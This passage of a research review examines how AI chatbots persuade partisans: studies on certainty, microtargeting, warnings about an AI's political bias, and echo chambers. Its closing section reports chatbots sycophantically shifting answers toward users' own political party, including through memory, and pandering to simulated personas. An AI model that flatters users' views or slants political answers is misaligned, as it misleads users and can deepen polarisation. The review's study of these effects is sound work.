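The same doubt applies to Chen and colleagues' result and to the Massachusetts experiment, where the chatbot arguing for legalisation had more effect on strong opponents than the one arguing against it had on strong supporters. In each experiment, the AI did better when it argued for what is usually the more liberal position. Concluding that conservatives are more persuadable would require showing that the two sides faced equally good arguments. In the experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, GPT-4.1 argued against economic opinions that most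 economists reject and persuaded people across partisan groups, which gives some reason to doubt that either party is immune.

### Certainty and party identity

Nearly every experiment reports something about how far participants' initial views were from the AI's position, which is easy to measure. Researchers pay much less attention to attitude strength and party identity. In their 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked some participants how confident they were and how much the issue mattered to them, but mainly used the answers to help the models tailor their arguments. Tailoring added less than half a point on average. The researchers break down their headline results by whether participants disagreed, but not by how sure they were.

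In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues asked people how warmly they felt towards each party or its candidate's voters, and recorded their ideology, interest in politics and other characteristics. They then used machine learning to look for the characteristics that best predicted a large persuasive effect. The strongest predictor in Canada was trust in AI, with people who trusted it more moving further. In Poland it was age, with older people moving less. Neither candidate preference nor warmth towards a side was the strongest predictor in either country.

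This is weak evidence that party attachment makes little difference. The search was exploratory, and warmth is only a rough substitute for identity, because a person can like the Liberals without saying "we" about them. The search was also for changes in the difference between rival chatbots, which can stay the same even when opponents and supporters respond very differently to each one, as the algebra above implies.

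In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, AI conversations lowered firm believers' average belief by 13 points from 80, closing about a sixth of the gap to zero. That share is similar to the one for strong opponents in Massachusetts and larger than the share Canadian and Polish voters seem to have closed. Attachment to a belief clearly didn't prevent change. But Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues note that AI can also move people towards conspiracy theories, so the result isn't simply due to the truth being more persuasive.

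A direct test would take people who all rate a candidate at, say, 85, measure their certainty and party identity separately, and randomly assign them to talk with an opposing chatbot or a neutral one. If the opposing chatbot moved certain people less than unsure ones, certainty would be associated with protection among people who started with the same rating. The same comparison could be made for party identity. The test would require only a large sample and a few more questions before the conversation.

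### Famous candidates and willing listeners

Opinions of famous politicians are harder to shift than opinions on policies. Chatbots arguing for opposite sides left Americans 2.9 points apart on Harris and Trump, but 22.7 points apart on the psychedelics measure. The figures are comparable in that both measure the gap between two opposing chatbots, but the second leaves out people with strong views. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. By late 2024, most Americans probably had little left to learn about Trump, so even a fair-minded voter would have given a few minutes of new arguments little weight.

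Party loyalty could also explain the contrast. Most people don't identify with a side on psychedelics, whereas a vote for president expresses which side they are on. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the best-known politicians also divide the parties most sharply. The parties also divide over election fraud, where the chatbot and articles that Linegar and colleagues tested lowered agreement with false rumours by only 0.32 points out of 10.

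Persuading someone on one issue doesn't necessarily change their views on others. The chatbots that changed minds about psychedelics had no detectable effect on opinions about cannabis. Similarly, a loyal voter might accept an AI's case on one policy without changing her other political views.

The effects also fade. About a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai, and 36% to 42% remained in the British experiments on GPT-4o. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues went back to people who had talked to an AI or a human five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. To maintain a larger effect, a campaign would probably have to talk to people repeatedly.

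A chatbot would also have to get opponents to listen. The participants in these experiments were volunteers, usually paid, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. In Britain, people could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they continued for seven on average, so they can't have found it too unpleasant. However, they had signed up to take surveys and weren't offered a friendlier chatbot as an alternative. A loyal voter at home can close the conversation at the first criticism of her candidate, or never start it. If the most committed people are also the quickest to do that, their commitment protects them in a way these averages don't measure.

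## Does tailoring a message to someone's politics make it more persuasive?

A loyal voter might listen longer and concede more if a chatbot talked about what she cares about and cited people she trusts. Campaigns call this microtargeting, which means using data about individuals or small groups to decide what to tell each of them. It became notorious after reports that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used it around the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American presidential election.

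The effect of tailoring is only the extra persuasion a tailored message achieves over an equally good untailored one. Suppose a campaign has two arguments against a candidate, one about taxes and one about hospitals, and wants to reach two equally large groups of voters. The table shows how many points each argument would move each group.

| | Tax argument | Hospital argument |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 8 |
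| Group 2 | 8 | 10 |

If each group gets the argument that suits it, everyone moves 10 points. If everyone gets the tax argument, the average is 9, so tailoring adds 1 point. If each group gets the wrong argument, the average is 8, so a researcher comparing well-matched messages with badly matched ones would report a gain of 2 points. Both gains are calculated correctly, but only the 1-point gain measures what the campaign gets from tailoring. Tailoring would add nothing if the two groups responded alike, however persuasive the arguments were.

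### What a file on the voter adds

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the added effect of tailoring in their British experiments by randomizing whether the AI used personal data. The simplest of their three methods was to put the participant's starting attitude, and her written explanation of it, into the model's instructions. The other two were to train models on personal data and to use it to choose between draft replies. Both added nine facts about the participant, such as her party and her trust in AI.

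Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no tailoring method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Conversations without tailoring moved people 8.5 points, so tailoring made them about 5% more persuasive. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

This estimate is precise, but it measures only the effect of giving the model a file on the person, which is one kind of tailoring. Even without the file, a user who writes that she would never trust the Conservatives with the health service has told the model much of what the file contains. In the same experiments, conversations moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that advantage may come from the model adapting to people's replies, although a conversation also has room for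 more facts.

Some of the strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned to the models were also forms of tailoring. Appealing to the listener's values was 0.8 points less persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive, and asking about the listener's views before arguing, which is known as deep canvassing, was 1.5 points less persuasive. Another strategy let the model choose its approach, so it could tell stories to one person and cite statistics to another. It was 1.4 points more persuasive than the plain instruction, but less persuasive than giving everybody facts.

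Tailoring of this kind may reduce the amount of information in a message. In the last of the three experiments, models told to use deep canvassing made 2.4 checkable claims per conversation, while models told to use facts made 21.8. Human canvassers might do better with these strategies, because people may see an AI as less empathetic.

### A chatbot that had to ignore the voter

In one version of their Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues gave the chatbot no information about the participant and also instructed it not to adapt to her concerns, questions or reactions. In the standard version, they told it which candidate she preferred and by how much, how likely she was to vote, and which issue she cared about and why.

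The rival chatbots left people 9.9 points apart in the standard version and about 8.4 points apart in the untailored one. This suggests that tailoring added about 0.8 points to each chatbot's effect, which is half the difference between the two versions. But the result is also consistent with no gain, since tailoring could have widened the gap by as much as 6 points or narrowed it by as much as 3.

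Tailoring probably doesn't explain the turnout results, although it first appears to have mattered more there. Compared with its rival, the standard pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised his supporters' stated chance of voting by 4.4 points, while the untailored one didn't raise it. But the effect also disappeared when the chatbot kept its information about the participant and lost only its detailed advice on how to persuade. Among Nawrocki's supporters, the estimated effect of tailoring was in the opposite direction.

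### Studies that found more, and studies that found nothing

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a much larger gain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

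The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent's side were 81% higher when they faced GPT-4 with these facts than when they faced a human without them. That figure combines the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a human with the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. Without the facts, the odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, although that difference could be due to chance. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 leaves an increase of about 49% for tailoring itself, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

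The debates also differed from ordinary political conversations because participants were assigned a side. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, arguing for an assigned side was enough to shift people's views towards it. Something similar seems to have happened in these debates, since participants in every condition except tailored GPT-4 tended to move towards the side they had argued for.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested single messages that an AI wrote to suit people's traits, including iPhone advertisements for extraverts and introverts. One of its studies matched political messages to people's ideology. People rated the matching messages as somewhat more persuasive and were willing to donate more to the politicians who used them. For each standard deviation that participants were more liberal, they offered about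 $2 more, out of $100, to a politician with a liberal message than to one with a conservative message.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements were slightly more persuasive when they matched people's personalities. They warn of a "manipulation machine" that could infer people's personalities from what they read and target them without human help.

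Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages tailored to participants' attributes and told it to hide that it was an AI and that it was targeting people. These messages were no more persuasive than untailored ones (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*). In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two of the researchers behind the iPhone study that this result doesn't rule out gains from better models or other methods. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that microtargeted messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

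| Study | Fitted to | Compared with | Measure | Added by tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Attitude and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Conversation without the data | Attitude, 0 to 100 | 0.43 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Preferred candidate, chance of voting, key issue | Chatbot told not to adapt | Candidate preference, 0 to 100 | About 0.8 points per chatbot, possibly zero |
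| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds of agreeing more | About 49% higher |
| Matz and colleagues, one study | Ideology | Message for the other ideology | Rated persuasiveness and donations | Small gain |
| Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky | Personality | Advertisements that didn't fit | Persuasiveness of advertisements | Small gain |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic attributes | Untailored message | Persuasion | None detected |
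| Argyle and colleagues | Personal attributes | Generic message | Persuasion | No clear gain |

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing different things. The ideology study by Matz and colleagues compared liberal messages with conservative ones, so its result is like the 2-point gain in the invented example. Some of the difference may come from how badly a conservative message suits a liberal. A campaign could avoid that mismatch without any data by sending everyone a message with broad appeal.

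The studies also measure different outcomes. People's ratings of how persuasive a message is may mostly reflect whether they agree with it. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people talk to a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes about topics such as space exploration. People rated the AI as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, even though there was less room to change their minds. Matching the AI's personality to theirs had little or no effect.

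The effect of tailoring may depend on both the kind of data and the length of the message. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little room, it helps to know which argument is most likely to persuade the other person. A model that makes twenty claims in a longer conversation will probably include that argument anyway. If so, personal data should be more useful for short advertisements than for long conversations, but these experiments didn't test that directly.

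Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose people's changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.43 points, an experiment would need about 34,000 people in each of the tailored and untailored groups. With only 500 people in each group, the measured gain would have to be at least about 2.5 points to be statistically significant, nearly six times its true size. Small studies would therefore usually miss an effect of this size, and those that detected it would greatly exaggerate it.

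A null result from a small study can also mislead. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but the much larger British experiments found that conversation had a substantial advantage. The British estimate of 0.43 points is the best available for the effect of adding personal data to a conversation about policy, though it doesn't rule out larger gains in other settings.

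### Are partisans easier to tailor to?

A chatbot that knows someone's party can infer a good deal about her values, the issues she follows, and the politicians and news outlets she trusts. Knowing whom she trusts may be the most useful, because it tells the chatbot whose endorsement to mention, and Tappin and colleagues found that a party leader's position often swayed people more than an argument did. But a message that opposes her views usually contradicts her party's leaders too, so the chatbot would have to find or invent a respected figure on her side who disagrees with them.

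There are also reasons to expect little benefit from knowing a voter's party. A campaign can use most of what party reveals by writing two versions of a message, without a file on each voter. A loyal partisan may also reveal her party in her first reply. In the experiments Coppock analysed, opposed groups responded by similar amounts to the same evidence, and where that is true, a campaign gains nothing by matching arguments to parties.

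Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report whether tailoring adds more for strong partisans than for weak ones. Researchers might be able to find out from the British data, since they include party, confidence and the importance of the issue.

Two results come close to testing whether commitment protects people from tailored persuasion. In the first, Salvi and colleagues sorted their debate topics by how strongly a separate group of 60 Americans felt about them. On the topics with the strongest opinions, the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 64% higher with tailored GPT-4 than with a human, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the estimate isn't far below the 81% for all topics and comes from only a third of the debates. The comparison is also with humans rather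 than untailored GPT-4, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. And because other people rated the topics, the ratings don't show whether a particular participant was committed.

The other result comes from Poland, where the benefit of tailoring seemed to depend on which candidate people preferred. Lin and colleagues' regression implies that tailoring widened the gap between the rival chatbots by about 6 points among people one standard deviation closer than average to Nawrocki, and narrowed it by about 3 points among people equally far towards Trzaskowski. This contrast was barely significant, and it is based on which side people were on, so it provides little evidence about how their attachment to that side mattered.

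### Longer histories

A few facts from a questionnaire reveal less about a person than months of conversation. An assistant with a long memory might know which arguments have changed a user's mind before, which sources she quotes and when she is in the mood to argue. Experiments in which people talk to a chatbot for nine minutes can't measure how much more persuasive that knowledge would make it.

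In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat longer histories. They had a language model write replies to toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. Some versions of the model received ten of the commenter's earlier posts, and others a summary of twenty. Simple methods that combined this history with the surrounding conversation produced replies that people rated more persuasive than generic ones. Several other methods made the replies worse.

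Recruited participants rated the replies, so the ratings don't show whether the commenters would have changed their minds. The study also used Llama 2, which is much weaker than current models. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment in which replies tailored to a hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. More information about a person doesn't guarantee a better message, at least when the model uses it poorly.

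### A million conversations

Even 0.43 points might matter to a campaign that could talk to enough people. Suppose it holds a million conversations, each with a different person, and the British averages apply. Without tailoring, the conversations would move people by a total of 8.5 million points, and tailoring would add 430,000. The campaign could get the same increase from about 51,000 more untailored conversations, so personal data is worth buying only if it adds less than about 5% to the cost of each conversation.

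These points don't convert directly into votes, because a vote changes only when someone's rating crosses a threshold. If people voted for a candidate whenever they rated her above 50, and tailoring raised everyone's rating by an extra 0.43 points, the number of extra votes would depend on how many people would otherwise rate her just below 50.

| How the million people are spread | Share in the last point below 50 | Extra votes |
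|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 100 | 1% | 4,300 |
| Mostly near the two ends | 0.2% | 860 |
| Nobody close to 50 | 0% | 0 |

The average shift is the same in all three cases. In a polarised electorate, much of it comes from loyal voters who warm slightly to the other side but still vote as before.

In the election experiments in three countries, each point of difference in candidate preference between people who talked to rival chatbots went with a difference of 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points in stated vote choice. At that rate, 0.43 points would mean roughly 2,700 to 5,700 stated votes per million conversations. If about 40% of the effect lasted a month, as in the British experiments, 1,100 to 2,300 of those votes would remain.

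Even these figures are probably too high, because the 0.43 points come from conversations about policies, not candidates. Vargiu and Nai estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. A gain of 2,000 votes per million, or a fifth of a percentage point, could still decide a very close election if the other campaign wasn't tailoring its messages equally well.

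## Does distrust of a politically biased AI protect partisans?

Even a well-tailored argument may fail if the voter thinks the chatbot favors the other party. A Democrat who hears a Republican strategist praise a tax cut discounts his argument before considering it, because she assumes he would have praised the cut whatever its merits and left out anything that didn't suit him.

### A warning about ChatGPT

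In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison measured how much this kind of distrust makes an AI less persuasive. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject. The study covered six such beliefs, including that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for citizens. In the initial sample, 93% of people held at least one. Over three rounds, ChatGPT tried to talk each participant out of the belief, with instructions to be as persuasive as it could without making up evidence.

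Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens, chosen at random. The first was blank. The second was a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that companies try to reduce bias. The third warned that ChatGPT had learned from material that favoured the opposing party, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one. The fourth added true facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a real photograph of him. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw him with Trump at the White House.

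| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | – |
| General notice about bias | About 1.17 | None detectable |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief completely, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

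The 28% loss in persuasion could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%, and the true figure may be towards the top of that range. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a mistaken belief and had no control group that discussed a neutral topic, so some of the fall in agreement in every group is probably regression to the mean. If agreement would have fallen by 0.2 points without any persuasion, the stronger warning reduced the real effect from 1.00 to 0.66 points, a loss of 34% that would still leave most of the effect in place.

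The warnings worked about equally well on strong and weak partisans, and on people who felt more or less hostile to the other party. Prior trust in AI made no detectable difference either. These comparisons split the sample into smaller groups, so they could have missed moderate differences. But they suggest that people don't need to be deeply loyal to their party to resist an AI they think favours the other one.

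### Arguing back

If people discounted whatever a biased AI told them, they would probably have put less effort into the conversation. To check this, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words people wrote and had a language model compare transcripts two at a time, judging which person argued more and, separately, which was more dismissive. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons, and the results gave every person a score, much as wins and losses give chess players a rating.

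People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but were not detectably more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning better than simple discounting. People in Little and Nunnari's experiments also handled evidence less fairly when they had a side to argue for. However, a fair-minded person who learns that a source may be slanted would also have good reason to question it more closely.

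They also found that warnings of bias reduced persuasion even when people's mistaken belief went against their own party's position, which is harder to explain as fair-minded caution. For example, some Democrats believed that tax cuts pay for themselves, which is more often a Republican view. After reading that ChatGPT had a conservative skew, they heard it argue against that view. A biased speaker who argues against his own side deserves more trust on that point, so a careful listener would not have held the bias against this argument. The same applies to Republicans who supported rent control and heard a supposedly liberal AI criticise it. These participants seem to have distrusted the AI without considering which way its bias would push the particular claim.

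### Why "written by AI" is a weaker warning

Telling people only that AI wrote a message has much less effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. Support rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the effect differed by only 0.1 points from the effect with no label. The data rule out the AI label reducing the effect by more than about 1.7 points, or 18% of the average.

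Messages labeled as AI-written were also not detectably less persuasive than those labeled as human-written, except among older people. This result may not apply to party conflicts, because Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies that few people had firm views on. They also suggest that a logical message full of evidence may persuade people regardless of who wrote it, and that the AI label might weaken a personal story more.

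Other research on AI labels has produced mixed results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI instead of a human. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Gallegos and colleagues, because people can rate a message lower and still move towards its conclusion, as Coppock's participants did with the death penalty studies.

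The table compares the labels and warnings that researchers have tested.

| What people learned | Study | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detectable |
| No AI is perfectly neutral | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detectable |
| This AI leans towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% to 28% |
| AI can have instructions to persuade, and may give only one side | *A light-touch AI literacy intervention* | 48% |

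A label that only identifies a message as AI-written doesn't show a reader which way it might mislead her. She may even find the label reassuring, since many people think of machines as objective. A label that gives the AI's political allegiance provides a direction and a motive to suspect, and also identifies the speaker as an opponent. The second and third rows are the best evidence for this difference, because they come from the same experiment and both screens mentioned bias.

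The warning in the last row complicates this explanation, because it mentioned no party and still cut persuasion by about half. Perhaps people become guarded when they suspect a speaker is trying to steer them, and party allegiance is only one reason to suspect it. But the percentages come from different topics and measures, so the 48% doesn't prove that a warning about persuasion is stronger than one about party.

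### Resisting true claims as well

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, distrust made people with mistaken beliefs less responsive to a correction that most economists would call accurate. A voter who discounts all of an AI's claims by 28% is partly protected from the false ones but also learns less from the true ones. In the most persuasive British conversations, about 70% of the AI's claims were accurate, so someone who discounted them all equally would have resisted more than two true claims for every false one.

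He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, found that distrust can protect people even less. They built one fact-checking chatbot that relied on left-leaning news outlets and another that relied on right-leaning ones. 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5 before and after checking them with these chatbots. Most noticed which way a chatbot leaned but generally followed its verdicts anyway.

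A chatbot's politics mattered mainly when it correctly said that a headline unwelcome to the reader's side was true. In the experiment where everyone used both chatbots, people's trust in these true headlines rose less if the chatbot seemed politically distant from them, but they accepted its verdicts on false headlines as readily as those of a chatbot closer to their views.

People's awareness of the slant also didn't protect them from the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in that headline fell by about 1 point, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it. People may have shown these chatbots little resistance because He and colleagues only listed the outlets each one used and never warned anyone that a chatbot was biased against their party.

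Distrust can also help false claims. According to The Debrief, later research found that AI labels made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

### Discrediting outsiders in advance

DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read one short warning, but some people hear similar warnings for years from sources they trust. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* how this can cut people off from evidence. In an echo chamber, someone has actively discredited outsiders, so members have learned to distrust them. People in an epistemic bubble just don't hear opposing voices, perhaps only because their friends agree with them. Nguyen argues that merely showing people the evidence can break a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

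A calculation shows how it might do so. Suppose a radio host tells a listener that the mainstream press is out to destroy her candidate. She thinks there is a 50% chance that he is right. If he is, she expects 95% of press reports to be hostile. If he isn't, she still expects 60% to be, because the candidate makes mistakes. She then reads five hostile reports. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the host is right is now

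(0.5 × 0.95⁵) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.6⁵) = 0.91

The reports have made her more certain that she shouldn't trust the press, when they might have corrected her view of the candidate. Her arithmetic is correct, which illustrates Nguyen's claim that people in an echo chamber may reason responsibly and still end up wrong. She mistakenly treats the five reports as independent, when they may all concern the same scandal, and she counts how many are hostile without checking whether they are accurate.

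The ChatGPT experiment is a small test of discrediting a source in advance. The warning weakened the correction but didn't reverse it. This result doesn't refute Nguyen, because a paragraph in a survey is much weaker than years of warnings from a trusted host. The warnings also made people slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general and less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again. That reluctance could matter more than the 28%, since an AI can't correct someone who avoids it. In He and colleagues' second experiment, people chose their own fact-checker, and 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the one on their side.

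It is unclear how many people live in echo chambers. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have defined the term in so many ways that their findings are often hard to compare.

### When is it reasonable to distrust an AI?

Distrust is reasonable if an AI is slanted and the slant affects the claim in question. There is good evidence that some models are slanted. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company, chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

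The slant is milder in ordinary answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's usual answers scored 0.72 with people on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 with those on the more conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama also did better with liberals, while Grok scored about the same with both.

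A Republican therefore has good reason to ignore GPT's advice on how to vote, but less reason to doubt a figure she can look up or a point that helps her own side. DiGiuseppe and Robison could truthfully link the same company to either party, so a warning about bias based on a few facts about Altman's donations is weak evidence of which way ChatGPT leans.

### How partisan are opinions of AI in 2026?

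Americans' opinions of AI companies have become more partisan, but in the opposite direction from what the models' answers would suggest. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The Harris Poll attributes the change partly to the Trump administration's embrace of AI and partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and the concentration of power. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a gap of only 1 point.

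Republicans now think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, although its model tends to give answers that liberals prefer. A Republican can admire OpenAI and still consider ChatGPT too liberal. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. But people who decide which AI models to trust by how their party feels about the companies behind them could end up distrusting the wrong models.

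Most people don't yet seem to have strong views about particular models. Slingshot Strategies' May 2026 *Focus Poll* found that most respondents didn't know enough about AI companies to tell them apart. Many people of all parties are also wary of AI in politics. Verasight's March 2026 survey, *Views on AI in elections*, found that 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide how to vote. If parties start telling their supporters which chatbots to avoid, many will be hearing about a chatbot's politics for the first time.

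### Citing sources from both sides

An AI could try to overcome distrust by citing sources that each party respects. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that this helps. Around the 2024 election, 1,265 people judged whether political statements were true, then saw other people's answers and could revise their own. For some, one of the answers came from a chatbot that argued for the truth and cited news outlets. People moved further towards the truth when the chatbot cited a politically mixed set of outlets than when all its sources leaned the same way.

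This evidence is only suggestive. The chatbot cited a mixture in 241 of about 1,200 rounds, and Proma and colleagues did not assign the mixtures at random. The statements with mixed sources may simply have been easier to prove. Some mixtures may also have paired a partisan outlet with a centrist one, such as the BBC, rather than with one from the other side. The chatbot also appeared as just another participant, so the result can't show that mixed sources restore trust in an AI that people already consider hostile.

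Stray and colleagues compared GPT answers that argued both sides of an issue with answers that argued only one. Answers with one short paragraph for each side received approval scores of 0.68 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals. Answers that took only the reader's side scored about 0.75, and those that took only the other side scored below 0.5. People on both sides therefore approved of a balanced answer nearly as much as one that agreed with them. Whether people said they trusted the model closely tracked their approval of its answer.

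However, these answers dealt with questions of value and didn't try to change anyone's mind. An AI correcting a factual mistake would mislead people if it gave both sides equal space, although it could cite a conservative economist to a conservative. Balanced answers also failed to satisfy some of the most committed people. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue didn't have two sides.

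## Are partisans more exposed to AI that takes their own side?

Most of the defences described so far work against messages people don't want to hear. Partisans argue with opposing messages, and they discount an AI if they think it favours the other party. An AI that takes their side meets little of this resistance, so commitment might make partisans more vulnerable to its persuasion, even if it protects them from an AI that opposes them.

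Under the Bayesian formula, this could happen to a fair-minded voter. Suppose she rates her candidate at 80, with a standard deviation of 10. An attack that implies a rating of 40, from a source she doubts (standard deviation 40), lowers her rating by 2.4 points. Praise that implies a rating of 100, from a source she trusts far more (standard deviation 10), raises it by 10 points, half of the 20-point gap. If she trusted both sources equally, the attack would move her twice as far as the praise. The praise therefore has more effect only if she trusts its source much more and it tells her something new, because praise she has already heard shouldn't move her at all.

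Partisans are at special risk only if three things are true: AI systems often take their side, partisans are less careful in examining what an AI tells them when it agrees with them, and these conversations make their views more extreme or lead them to act.

### How far do chatbots lean towards the user?

ChatGPT can use its memory of earlier conversations when someone asks about an election. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers tested how that memory affects its answers. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, because ChatGPT's answers vary even under identical conditions. Two AI models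 then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or a little under 0.1 points on the rating scale. The raters found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The sources and tone didn't change much either, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised.

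The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and they measured the AI's answers, not whether those answers changed anyone's mind. A shift towards the user's party also doesn't always produce an answer that favours it. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so memory made his answer more balanced. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and, with memory on, one rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate. The average shift could include many cases of both kinds, and it doesn't show whether strong partisans get more slanted answers than weak ones.

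Chatbots may move further towards users' views when users argue with them. In *AI Pandering*, an AI model played users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and tried to persuade ChatGPT and Grok on immigration, elections and vaccines. The chatbots moved towards the simulated user's views in 60% to 90% of conversations, and most strongly with the extreme personas. They also recommended different reading to different personas. For example, 98% of Grok's recommendations of books by the left-wing writer Naomi Klein went to the most left-wing persona.

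These figures probably exaggerate what ordinary users experience. The personas had instructions to persuade, and the model playing them decided when the chatbot had agreed. *AI Pandering* also gave them some positions that almost anyone could accept, such as that people have a right to question official medical claims. But chatbots do commonly side with users. According to Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026), all 21 language models that researchers tested adapted to the user's political bias. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, though the study concerned personal conduct, not politics.

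People also seek out agreement. In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 2025) found that participants preferred chatbots that validated their political views to ones that challenged them, and chose the validating ones more often. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

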